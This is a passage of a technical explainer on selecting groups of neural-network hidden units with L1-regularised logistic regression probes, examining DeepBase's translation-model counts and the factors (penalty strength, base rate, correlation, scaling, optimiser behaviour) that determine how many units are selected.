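# Selecting groups of hidden units with L1-regularised logistic regression, and what the size of a group means

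## Hidden units, probes and the L1 penalty

L1-regularised logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from many measurements while ignoring most of them. Researchers use it to study the inner workings of neural networks that process text. Such a network computes hundreds or thousands of internal numbers for every word it reads, one from each hidden unit. The method selects a smaller group of units whose numbers a simple formula can use to predict some property of the word, such as whether it is a verb. In *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a network that translates English into German and found groups of very different sizes: 372 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions and 9 for full stops. The meaning of these sizes depends on how the method selects the units.

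### From a sentence to a table

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. In a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, hidden units also receive activations from the previous word, so an activation depends partly on earlier words.

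Take a toy network with three hidden units and the sentence "She sings and dances." Suppose each word enters as two numbers, c and d: (1, 0) for "She", (0, 2) for both "sings" and "dances", (1, 1) for "and", and (0, 0) for the full stop. Unit 1 computes max(0, d − c + half its own previous activation). Unit 2 computes max(0, c − d), and unit 3 computes max(0, 1 − c − d). This gives one row of activations per word:

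| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Is a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| and | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dances | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| . | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At "and" the two inputs cancel in unit 1, and its activation of 1 is entirely left over from "sings".

A person or a tagging program fills in the last column, writing 1 beside every word that has the property and 0 beside the rest. Rows can also stand for single characters or whole passages. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a network that reads database queries character by character, where the column for the keyword SELECT has a 1 for each of its six letters and a 0 for every other character. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, label passages as human-written or AI-written. For each passage they record 768 activations at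 one fixed position in each of the 12 layers of BERT, a text-encoding network, which makes 9,216 columns.

The rows marked 0 matter as much as the rows marked 1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the property "is a politician". If the table contains only people's names, with politicians marked 1 and everyone else marked 0, it can't be used to distinguish "is a politician" from "is about politics". If the rows marked 0 are random words instead, it can't be used to distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person".

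Many papers call hidden units neurons, but Blicharz and Grunwald point out that the word has two meanings. Some researchers use it for any coordinate of a network's internal state. Others, including Gurnee and colleagues, use it only for units inside the feed-forward layers of a transformer (the design behind most current language models), measured just after the non-linear function. Because that function acts on each unit separately, a single unit is more likely to mean something on its own. Here "neuron" has the broad sense unless a study restricts it.

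### The probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the property column from the activation columns. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a network f maps a text x to an output, f_l(x) denotes the activations at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. In the cases considered here, training adjusts only the probe and leaves the network fixed.

Logistic regression is a common choice for g. It gives each unit j a weight w_j, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

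p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the row of activations and w·x is short for w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … over all units. For the toy table, the weights (4, 0, 0) and b = −6.5 give a probability of 0.82 for "sings" and 0.97 for "dances". The probability is 0.18 for the full stop, 0.08 for "and" and nearly 0 for "She". With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies all five correctly using only unit 1.

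Training searches for weights that make the log loss small. A row labelled 1 contributes −log p and a row labelled 0 contributes −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake is expensive. The average loss in the example is 0.10. Doubling both the weight and the constant brings it down to 0.02, and because unit 1 separates the verbs perfectly, there is no point at which larger weights stop helping. A penalty on the weights puts an end to this. With the L1 penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

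average log loss + λ(|w_1| + |w_2| + … )

where λ, the penalty strength, sets the price of weight. At λ = 0.1, the weight of 4 adds 0.4 to the total, four times the loss itself, and a smaller weight does better overall.

Software often takes an inverse strength C instead of λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Blicharz and Grunwald report C = 0.005. This convention sums the losses rather than averaging them, so the same C corresponds to a smaller λ when there are more examples.

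### Why some weights are exactly zero

Ridge regression, an older technique, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights but generally doesn't remove any units. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, replaced the squares with absolute values and called the result the lasso, for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The original lasso fits a linear model by least squares while keeping the sum of the absolute weights below a limit, which is equivalent to adding a penalty on that sum with some λ. Tibshirani also applied the lasso to logistic regression in that paper, predicting whether a spinal deformity was present in 83 cases.

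Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is ½(w − 0.3)², which is smallest at w = 0.3. Adding an L1 penalty of 0.5|w| moves the best weight to exactly zero. From w = 0, a small step upwards reduces the loss at a rate of 0.3 per unit of weight but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so the total rises. A step downwards raises both the loss and the penalty.

A squared penalty of the same strength, ½ × 0.5w², gives a different result because its slope at zero is zero. A small enough step away from zero therefore always reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. The best weight is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 5 reduces the weight to 0.05, but no finite strength makes it zero.

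A weight stays non-zero under both penalties if its unpenalised best value is large enough. If that value is 2, for example, the absolute-value penalty reduces it to 1.5 and the squared penalty reduces it to 1.33. Tibshirani explains that, for uncorrelated predictors, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero if the weight reaches it, while ridge regression multiplies every weight by the same factor.

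Tibshirani also gives a picture for two weights. The points where |w_1| + |w_2| stays within the limit form a square standing on a corner. Curves of equal loss are ellipses around the unpenalised best point, and the lasso solution lies where a growing ellipse first touches the square. This is often at a corner, where one of the weights is zero. For ridge regression the region is a disc, which has no corners. With hundreds of units, the same trade-off between loss and penalty applies to each unit, given the weights of all the others.

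An L1 penalty can leave in predictors that don't influence the outcome. Tibshirani simulated data sets of 20 observations with eight correlated predictors, three of which influenced the outcome. With λ tuned for good prediction, the lasso kept exactly those three in only 2.5% of the runs. It kept all three, usually with others, in 95.5% of the runs, and it kept between five and six predictors on average.

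In practice, a weight that is exactly zero in the mathematical solution may not be exactly zero after training. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that including the L1 term in the loss and training by small gradient steps leaves weights near zero instead of at zero. Its remedy is soft thresholding, in which the program moves each weight towards zero by a small fixed amount after every training step and sets it to exactly zero if the move would take it past zero. In preliminary experiments with Adam, a popular training algorithm, the number of non-zero weights stayed high whatever the value of λ. Sellam and colleagues train their default L1 probe with Adam, so this problem may affect their counts.

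### The selection procedure

The usual way of going from a network to a group of units has six steps.

1. Run labelled texts through the network and store the activations.
2. Standardise each unit: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both on the training texts only.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
4. Keep the units with non-zero weights. These are the selected group, and their number is the group size.
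5. Refit a second probe on the selected units alone, usually with a squared penalty.
6. Test that probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.

Step 2 standardises the activations because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the scale of the units. A unit whose activations range from 0 to 0.01 needs a weight a hundred times larger than that of a unit ranging from 0 to 1 to have the same effect on the prediction. Without standardising, the fit would tend to drop the smaller-scale unit for that reason alone. The penalty also shrinks the weights it does not remove, and the refit in step 5 corrects this. Before the refit, the L1 probe's score reflects both the quality of the selected units and this shrinkage.

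Studies depart from the recipe in ways that affect the group. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, follow the steps in order but adjust the penalty until the fit keeps roughly the number of units they want. They then compare the refitted probe with probes on 30 random groups of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues also choose the number, k, beforehand, and call the result a k-sparse probe. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) keeps only units with positive weights, which excludes any unit whose activation counts as evidence against the property. By default, DeepBase skips the refit and scores the L1 probe itself by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been the test set.

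### Measuring how well a probe does

Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, is a poor guide when the property is rare. If 40 of 1,000 words have the property, a base rate of 4%, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 96% of the time without identifying any of the 40.

Suppose a better probe marks 50 words, 30 of them correctly. It has 30 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP) and 10 false negatives (FN), which are the words it missed. Three further measures use these numbers:

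precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 30/50 = 0.60

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 30/40 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

This probe's accuracy is 97%, barely above that of the useless one, whose F1 is zero. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and Gurnee and colleagues use it as their main measure because they care more about the examples that have the property than about those that lack it. They suggest that high recall with low precision may mean that the selected neurons respond to several unrelated things, or that the network represents a broader property than the labelled one. High precision with low recall may mean that the network represents a narrower property, such as "is a French noun" when the label is "is French".

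### From a count to a conclusion

Several studies treat group size as information about the network. Sellam and colleagues use "more distributed" to mean "spread over more units". *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses the number of neurons selected for each label to judge how localised or distributed a property is, and finds that interjections occupy fewer neurons than nouns do. *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models* (2022) reports that personal pronouns occupy few neurons while past-tense verbs need many, and links this to the variety of roles such verbs play. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) goes further and concludes from similar counts that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties and distributes its neurons accordingly.

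A property with many selected units is not necessarily important to the network or widely represented in it, even when it has 372 selected units and another property has 9. Inferring importance or wide representation from the count conflates four questions whose answers could differ. A property might be easy to predict from nine units, equally easy to predict from nine hundred others, and have no effect on the network's outputs.

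Readability is how well a probe can predict the property from a given set of units. According to Belinkov, researchers often take good probe performance to indicate readability, among other things. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which is impossible to tell without a comparison.

The count is the number of units that a particular fit keeps. It is specific to one probe, trained on one set of texts with one penalty strength.

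An L1 probe can leave out redundant units, meaning units that carry the same information as the ones it selects. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Zou and Hastie's result that the lasso chooses arbitrarily among correlated predictors. Where activations correlate, a selected group may be one of many that would have worked.

A probe's selection of units does not show whether the network uses them to translate a sentence or predict a word. Belinkov stresses that training a probe takes no account of the network's own task. The probe is fitted to activations and labels, without using the translation or prediction that the network produced. To find out whether the network uses the selected units, researchers have to change their activations and observe what happens to the output.

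## A translation model: 372 units for verbs, 62 for conjunctions, 9 for full stops

The three counts come from a demonstration of DeepBase, software that searches a network's hidden units for properties the user specifies. Sellam and colleagues presented it in 2019 at SIGMOD, a database conference. Much of their paper is about making such searches fast. It gives the counts in one sentence, as an example of how widely group sizes vary, and omits some details needed to interpret them.

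### A property as a function

The user gives DeepBase a set of texts, some hidden units, a property and a statistical measure. The property is a function that reads a text and returns one number for each symbol (a word or a character). The number is usually 1 or 0, as in the last column of the table for "She sings and dances," but it can also be a count, such as how many brackets are open at that point.

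The same idea can be written as more than one function. For text in brackets, one function might return 1 at every character from the opening bracket to the closing one, and another might return 1 only at the two brackets. A unit that stays active inside brackets would match the first function well and the second poorly. So a failed search may only mean that the user wrote the wrong version of the property.

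Some of DeepBase's measures, such as correlation, score each unit alone. In the toy table, unit 1 has a correlation of 0.85 with the verb column, while units 2 and 3 each have a correlation of −0.41. Other measures, such as logistic regression, score a group of units together. The F1 of the probe is the group's score, and each unit's weight is its individual score. The two kinds of measure can rate the same unit differently. Units 2 and 3 look moderately informative on their own, but a probe that has unit 1 can classify all five words without them.

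A unit's weight therefore depends on which other units are in the fit. Sellam and colleagues point out that a logistic regression on one layer gives different weights from a regression on the whole network. The count of 372 comes from a fit to one layer, and the probe might have kept fewer of that layer's units if it had also been given the other layer's.

In a short earlier paper, *I Like the Way You Think!*, the same group (Sellam, Lin and colleagues) tried the approach without selecting units. The paper describes Luigi, a forerunner of DeepBase. One of the group's networks had four recurrent units and evaluated logical expressions such as 1|0&1&1. They wrote a small program that solves the same task by moving between a few states, and a logistic regression on the four units predicted the program's state with more than 99% accuracy. There is little need to select the relevant units when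 there are only four, but for larger networks they named regularisation as the next step for doing so.

### The translation study

The network in the DeepBase study is a public English-to-German model from OpenNMT, an open-source translation toolkit. Its encoder processes the English sentence and its decoder generates the German one. Each has two layers of 500 LSTM units. An LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much it retains from earlier words. The study probes only the encoder, where layer 0 receives the words and passes its activations to layer 1.

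Sellam and colleagues used the 46 part-of-speech tags of CoreNLP, a program that tags English text automatically, as labels. They added seven phrase types, including noun phrases and verb phrases, for a total of 53 properties. A phrase label can cover words of several kinds. In "She sings and dances", "sings and dances" is a verb phrase, so "and" has the property "is in a verb phrase" but not "is a verb".

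They first repeated a 2017 study by Belinkov and colleagues that predicted part-of-speech tags from a translation encoder. The training set had 4,823 sentences averaging 24.2 words, or about 117,000 words. For technical reasons, the two methods had to run on separately trained networks. Even so, they had similar precision for each tag, with a correlation of 0.84 across the tags that made up at least 1.5% of the data. This is decent evidence that parts of speech can be read from such encoders. It is not evidence about group size, because these probes used all the units they were given.

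Sellam and colleagues fitted L1-regularised logistic regressions to each layer separately and took the units with non-zero weights as the groups. Layer 0 gave a higher F1 and a larger group for most properties. They consider this consistent with earlier work that found layer 0 slightly more predictive and more distributed. In layer 1, the groups contained 372 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and 9 for punctuation such as the full stop.

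The verb, conjunction and full-stop groups make up 74%, 12% and just under 2% of the layer's 500 units. The verb probe discarded only about a quarter of the layer, so its group is hardly a selection. The three groups could be entirely separate, since their sizes add up to 443, or the verb group could contain all the conjunction and full-stop units. Sellam and colleagues don't report the overlap or the F1 of these three probes, so the verb probe could have kept the most units and still performed worst.

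The paper describes the 372 units as ones that "detect verbs", but the procedure doesn't support a description that strong. The regression weights can be negative, so a unit that is active on nouns would also count towards the 372, because it is useful evidence that a word is not a verb.

CoreNLP has separate tags for different verb forms, such as the past tense and the base form, and the paper does not specify whether the 372 units are for one of these tags or for all verbs together. The tag for full stops also covers question marks and exclamation marks, although full stops are probably far more common than either in ordinary text.

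### The same probe on an untrained network

Sellam and colleagues also examined an untrained network with the same architecture. For this comparison they used an L2 (squared) penalty instead of L1 and gave the probe all 1,000 encoder units at once. The probe's F1 for full stops was high in both networks. Its F1 for numerals, adverbs, past-tense verbs, noun phrases and verb phrases was far higher in the trained network, and the untrained network did poorly on almost all such properties.

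An untrained network can be a good source of information about punctuation, probably because a full stop is always the same symbol. Each word enters the network as a fixed list of numbers. In an untrained network that list is random, but it is the same every time the word appears, and some trace of it survives the random layers that follow. To detect full stops, the probe only has to learn the trace of one symbol. "Verb" covers thousands of different words with unrelated lists, so the probe would have to learn them one by one and could not recognise a verb that was missing from its training texts.

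Full stops would have been readable even without training, so the group of nine units in the trained network could score well just because the identity of the input symbol passes through them. This weakens the interpretation that training produced a small set of units for recognising where sentences end.

The comparison doesn't show whether the group is small because of training. An L2 probe generally keeps every unit, so it gives no count for the untrained network to compare with the nine units. Another of the paper's results suggests that training did make a difference. When Sellam and colleagues correlated single units with the properties, they found high correlations only in the trained network, where some units tracked full stops or commas and one tracked the length of the sentence.

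A property can be easy to read from many units together even if no single unit correlates strongly with it. Suppose full stops shift each unit's activation by only 0.2 standard deviations. With one full stop in every 24 words, the correlation for a single unit is about 0.04, so one unit is nearly useless for identifying full stops. But if 400 such units otherwise vary independently, adding them up, with signs chosen to align the shifts, gives a shift of 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard deviations, and a probe can separate full stops from other words almost perfectly.

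So random weights may scatter the signal for full stops across many units, and training may gather it into a few. One could test this by fitting the L1 probe to layer 1 of the untrained network with the same penalty. If the probe still kept about nine units, training would have little to do with the size of the group, whereas 100 units would suggest that the network had learned to concentrate the signal. Sellam and colleagues do not report such a fit.

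### Which weights count as zero

Counting the units in a group is also difficult because DeepBase, by default, trains its L1 probe with the standard Adam settings of Keras, a neural-network library, and Adam tends to leave weights near zero instead of at zero. This happens because of how gradient methods treat the corner of the absolute-value function.

The one-weight example from the previous section shows what goes wrong. The loss is ½(w − 0.3)², the penalty is 0.5|w|, and the exact solution is w = 0. A gradient method needs the slope of the penalty, which is 0.5 for positive weights, −0.5 for negative ones, and undefined at zero. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, note that standard software for computing gradients uses a slope of 0 there. The penalty then has no effect on a weight that is already at zero. If the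 step size is 0.1, the loss moves the weight from 0 to 0.03. The next three values are 0.007, −0.014 and 0.068, and the weight keeps jumping around zero.

Soft thresholding gives the right answer from the same start. It first moves the weight to 0.03, as before, then shrinks it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, stopping at zero. Raff and Holt instead compare the slopes of the loss and the penalty whenever a weight is at zero, and let the weight move only if the loss is steeper. Here the loss has a slope of 0.3 and the penalty 0.5, so the weight stays at zero. They add that plain gradient methods, including Adam, mostly work badly on L1 problems in practice.

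This has been known since at least 2008, when Langford, Li and Zhang explained in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* that each gradient update adds two decimal numbers, and very few such pairs add up to exactly zero. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) makes the same point about a family of training methods that includes Adam.

*GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) proves this for an extreme case with no data, where the loss is just the penalty and the best value of every weight is zero. The weights start at random values between −1 and 1, and the step size stays constant. With probability 1, Adam never brings any of them to exactly zero. If a weight did land on zero, the next step would move it away, because Adam carries over momentum from earlier steps.

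Kumar also gives a numerical example with ordinary gradient descent. A weight starts at 0.5053 and the step size is 0.01. With a penalty strength of 1, the weight falls steadily, then alternates between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With a strength of 100, each step has length 1, so the weight alternates forever between 0.5053 and −0.4947, much further from zero than with the weaker penalty.

Training a real probe on data as well as a penalty makes it no easier for a weight to reach exactly zero. If Sellam and colleagues had trained their translation probes with Adam and counted every non-zero weight, they should have found nearly 500 units for every property. They found 372, 62 and 9, so they must have done something else. They may have treated weights below some small cut-off as zero, or used a different solver, since DeepBase also accepts models from scikit-learn, whose L1 solvers do produce exact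 zeros. The paper gives neither a cut-off for the translation counts nor the penalty strength.

If there was a cut-off, the counts depend on it and on details of how the regression was trained that have nothing to do with the translation network. In one of Kumar's experiments, which fine-tuned an image classifier with an L1 penalty and ordinary gradient descent, more than 90% of the weights were smaller than 0.00001 under a weak penalty, but fewer than 0.2% were under a much stronger one. Fitting an image classifier, with its millions of weights, is a harder problem than fitting a logistic regression, but anyone using a cut-off would still want to check that the number of selected units falls as the penalty rises, as it usually should.

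Langford and colleagues also object that a cut-off can remove a weight that is small only because training has hardly updated it, as can happen with features absent from most examples, such as rare words. This is less of a worry with LSTM units, which output a number for every word. But DeepBase can optionally stop training once a probe's score has settled, when some weights may still be moving towards zero. Stopping a little later could then give a smaller group with the same F1.

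Even if the solver produced exact zeros, the missing penalty strength would make the count of 372 hard to interpret. At a high enough λ every weight is zero, and as λ falls, more units enter the fit. Raff and Holt complain that papers on L1 solvers often test only penalties so strong that about 100 features survive out of millions, and that many of these papers report neither the penalty strength C nor the number of features kept. Here, the 372 units could be the result of a mild penalty, and a stronger one might have left 40 with little loss of accuracy.

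The order of the three counts is probably more reliable than the counts themselves. If all three properties had the same penalty and cut-off, changing these would change every count but might well leave the order the same. The order could have an uninteresting explanation, though, such as verbs being more common than full stops.

### Checking the selected units by swapping symbols

Even if the counting problem were solved, some of the selected units might have nothing to do with the property. Sellam and colleagues describe their approach as a form of data mining and warn that it can produce false positives, because it tests so many combinations of units and properties. In the translation study, 1,000 units and 53 properties make 53,000 pairs. If no unit were related to any property, and each pair had a 1% chance of passing a significance test by luck, about 530 pairs would pass.

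DeepBase therefore includes a check that changes the text and measures how the units respond. It keeps the beginning of a text fixed and replaces the next symbol in two ways, one that keeps the label the same and one that changes it. Its example is the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty." with the property "is a coordinating conjunction". Replacing "and" with "or" keeps the label at 1, while replacing it with "chicken" changes the label to 0. Units that track the property should respond more to "chicken" than to "or".

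The program repeats this for many texts and records how much each swap changes the activations. It then computes a silhouette score, which is near 1 if the label-changing and label-preserving swaps form distinct clusters and near 0 if they overlap. For comparison, it does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen units.

To check whether L1 selection and the swap test give correct answers, Sellam and colleagues needed a network in which they knew where the detectors were. They built one by training a recurrent network of 16 units to predict the next character in strings such as 0(1(2((44)))). The brackets nest up to four deep, and each digit shows the current level, though some levels have no digits.

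They assigned four of the 16 units to a chosen property and added a term to the training loss that pushed the activations of these four towards the property's value. The full loss was

w × (mismatch between the four units and the property) + (1 − w) × (error in predicting the next character)

with w = 0.5 by default. They also varied w and the number of assigned units. Then they fitted an L1 logistic regression to the network and selected the units that scored above 15.

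That is a very demanding cut-off. A unit's score is its weight in the probe, so when the activation of a unit at the cut-off rises by 1, the odds of the property go up by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million. The cut-off also limits the penalty. A probe that ignores all units and predicts the base rate has an average log loss of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the best fit's loss and penalty cannot add up to more than this. A weight of 15 adds 15λ to the total, so λ must be below 0.69/15, or about 0.046, for any unit to pass. At the λ of 0.1 used in the previous section's example, no unit could have passed.

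The first test used the property "is a bracket". Swapping an opening bracket for a closing one, or the reverse, preserves this label, while swapping an opening bracket for a digit changes it. The selected units clearly separated the two kinds of swap, but random units did not. This held for every value of w that Sellam and colleagues tried, and results were similar when they changed the number of assigned units.

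Sellam and colleagues then tried two properties that turned out to be harder. For one of them, the current nesting level, the selected units did no better than random ones. They observe that this property is nearly identical to the network's own task. Most of the 16 units plausibly carried information about the level, in which case a random group would react to the swaps about as strongly as the selected group.

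The other was "the nesting level is 4". In these strings the digit 4 appears only at level 4, so a unit that detects the digit can look like one that tracks the brackets. Replacing the 4 can distinguish the two. A unit that tracks the level should barely react if another digit replaces the 4, because the number of open brackets stays the same, but it should react strongly if an opening bracket does, because the level changes. A unit that detects the digit should react to both replacements, since both remove the 4.

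The selected units reacted similarly to both kinds of swap. Sellam and colleagues conclude that the four units had probably learned to recognise the character 4, even though the extra training term was meant to make them follow the nesting level. The result seems to be stronger evidence that the units don't track the level than that they detect the digit, because units that responded to neither the level nor the digit would also have shown no difference between the swaps. Putting a 4 at a shallower level would be a more direct test, because a digit detector should respond to it there too.

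These experiments give some support to L1 selection, but they used a different version from the one that produced the translation counts. Their groups include only units with weights above 15, which excludes any unit with a modest or negative weight. The group of 372 supposedly includes every unit with a nonzero weight, and many of those weights could be tiny. The test network is also very small, and its detectors were deliberately built in. Sellam and colleagues call this a weak form of ground truth, since a network may not need all four assigned units to represent a property.

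Symbol swapping also shows only what the units respond to, not whether the rest of the network uses them. Luigi's design had included a check that came closer to testing this, in which the program forces a unit to a chosen value, lets the network generate text and looks for the property in the output. In DeepBase, Sellam and colleagues mention removing high-scoring units and measuring the effect on the output, but leave it to future work.

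The paper reports no swap results for the translation groups, although the experiment would be simple for the nine full-stop units. It would replace a full stop with either a question mark, which keeps the tag, or a comma, which changes it. If the units reacted about equally to both swaps, they would more likely be detecting one particular character than the end of a sentence, much like the units that were supposed to follow nesting level 4.

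## What determines the number of selected units: a worked calculation

An L1 probe selects a unit only if moving that unit's weight away from zero would reduce the prediction loss faster than it increases the penalty. This depends on λ, how common the property is, what information the other units already provide, and how the network distributes information across its units. The probe can therefore select very different numbers of units for two properties at the same λ, even if the network represents them equally well.

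### When a weight stays at zero

Suppose the probe gives a word the probability p, and the word's label y is 1 or 0. Call y − p the prediction error. If the probe's score for that word, w·x + b, rises by a small amount, the word's log loss falls by y − p times that amount. Raising the weight w_j raises the score by x_j times as much. So as w_j rises, the average log loss falls at the rate

g_j = average over all words of x_j(y − p)

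Call g_j the pull of unit j. As in the earlier example with a single weight, a weight leaves zero only if this reduces the loss faster than it adds penalty, which grows at the rate λ. The weight therefore stays at zero exactly when

|g_j| ≤ λ

Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007) give this condition and its counterpart for the selected units in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*. A selected unit's weight grows until its pull falls to exactly λ in size. If the solver converged, all 372 verb units in the translation model have pulls of the same size, whatever their weights.

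The toy table for "She sings and dances." shows the rule at work. With all weights at zero, the probe predicts the base rate of 0.4 for every word, so the error is 0.6 for the two verbs and −0.4 for the other three words. Unit 1 has activations of 0, 2, 1, 2.5 and 1.25, and its pull is

(2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.6 − 1.25 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.36

Units 2 and 3 each have an activation of 1 on a single non-verb, so each has a pull of −0.4/5 = −0.08. At λ = 0.1, only unit 1 has a pull larger than λ in absolute value. Its weight rises to about 2.2, at which point its pull has fallen to 0.1. The pulls of units 2 and 3 are then about −0.005 and −0.055, so their weights stay at zero and the group has one unit.

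The probe keeps no units when λ is at or above the largest starting pull, which is 0.36 here. Koh and colleagues call this threshold λmax and express their penalties as fractions of it. On a spam data set with 57 features, their model kept 8 features at half of λmax and 52 at a hundredth of it.

The condition can also be used to decide which near-zero weights count as zero. Koh and colleagues count a weight as zero if its pull is at most 0.9999λ, so they don't need a cut-off on the weight itself. This works only if the solver has come very close to the exact solution, which is doubtful for a probe trained with Adam.

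### Base rate

Let π be the base rate, and suppose the units are standardised. With all weights at zero, the probe predicts π for every word. The error is 1 − π on words that have the property and −π on the rest. If the unit's average activation is m_1 on words with the property and m_0 on the others, its starting pull is

π(1 − π)m_1 − (1 − π)πm_0 = π(1 − π)Δ

where Δ = m_1 − m_0 is the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half the words have the property and shrinks quickly as the property gets rarer. At λ = 0.02, a unit can be the first to enter only if its Δ exceeds these values:

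| Base rate π | π(1 − π) | Δ needed at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 0.0384 | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 0.0291 | 0.69 |

To be selected, a unit must shift more than four times as far for a property that 3% of words have as for one that 15% have. Part of this gap comes from measuring the shift in standard deviations. The correlation between a unit and the label is Δ√(π(1 − π)), where Δ is the shift and π is the fraction of words with the property. The unit needs a correlation of 0.12 for the rarer property and 0.06 for the more common one, a difference of only a factor of two.

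In the example from the previous section, full stops shift each of 400 independent units by 0.2 standard deviations. One word in 24 is a full stop, so each unit has a starting pull of 0.008. This is below λ = 0.02, so the solution leaves every weight at zero. The group is empty, although the 400 units together separate full stops from other words almost perfectly. If a property with a base rate of 15% shifts the same units by the same amount, each starting pull is 0.0255, which exceeds λ. With plenty of data, the units are interchangeable and get equal weights, so the probe keeps all 400.

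Researchers can remove the effect by weighting the words so that the group with the property and the group without it have equal total weight. The starting pull is then Δ/4 for every property.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Suppose two units are identical, and the best fit needs a total weight of 2 on their shared activation. The weights could be (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5) or (1, 1). All three give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, 2λ, so the group size could be one or two, and the data don't determine which. With ten identical units, it could be anything from one to ten. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that this happens with identical predictors in general.

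The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. The sum of squared weights is 4 for (2, 0), 2.5 for (1.5, 0.5) and 2 for (1, 1), so the equal split has the smallest penalty and the elastic net selects both copies. With ten copies, it would select all ten.

Exact ties can also arise without exact copies. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) describes a data set with five observations and ten predictors on which two algorithms, at the same λ, selected four and three predictors. Both answers were correct, and all solutions to the same problem make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute weights. The paper also shows that ties have probability zero if the inputs vary continuously, for both logistic regression and least squares. Hidden units generally vary continuously, so the exact solution has a definite number of selected units.

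That count can still depend on tiny differences. This is easy to check by hand with least squares, where giving one standardised unit a weight w lowers its own pull by w and another unit's pull by w times their correlation. Suppose units A and B have a correlation of 0.99 and starting pulls of 0.30 and 0.29, with λ = 0.1. Unit A gets a weight of 0.20, which lowers its pull to 0.1. This also lowers B's pull to 0.29 − 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.092, which is below λ, so B is not selected. If B had started at 0.31, as it might on another sample of text, B would have been selected instead of A. Both are selected only if their starting pulls are within about 0.002 of each other.

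An elastic net, which adds a squared penalty of ½ × 0.5w² per unit to the L1 penalty, keeps both units, with weights of 0.088 for A and 0.069 for B. Zou and Hastie prove for least squares that the difference between two such weights is at most a constant times √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the units, so the weights become equal as ρ approaches 1.

An L1 probe can keep redundant units if each has its own noise. Any 300 of the 400 units in the full-stop example would do nearly as well as the full group, but averaging over more units cancels more of the noise, so a probe with a low enough λ keeps all 400. An L1 probe drops units that repeat one another's noise as well as the signal.

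### Scale

At λ = 0.1 in the toy table, unit 3 ended with a pull of −0.055 and was not selected. If the software had recorded its activation on the full stop as 10 instead of 1, the pull would have been −0.55 and the unit would have been selected. The rescaled unit carries no more information, but it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so its L1 penalty is a tenth as large.

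Standardising the activations prevents such accidents and can also change the number of selected units. In the toy table, it raises the starting pulls from 0.36 to 0.42 for unit 1 and from −0.08 to −0.20 for units 2 and 3. At λ = 0.1, the probe then keeps unit 3 as well as unit 1, so the group has two units instead of one. Sellam and colleagues do not say whether they standardised the activations before fitting their translation probes.

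Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, compared standardising features with dividing each one by its largest absolute value. The lasso selected different features under the two methods on the four data sets they used. In one data set, the five features with the largest weights under standardising all had weights of exactly zero under the alternative, even though both fits used a λ chosen by cross-validation.

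Larsson and Wallin also study features that are either 0 or 1. If a share q of the values are 1, and the feature has a fixed effect on the outcome, its pull after standardising is proportional to √(q(1 − q)). A feature that is on for 1% of the examples therefore needs about five times the effect of one that is on for half of them to have the same pull. This is separate from the base rate of the label. An L1 probe may drop hidden units that are inactive on most words, even if they matter a great deal on the few words that activate them. For the lasso, Larsson and Wallin find that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation removes this dependence on q, but makes the weights noisier.

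### Rotation

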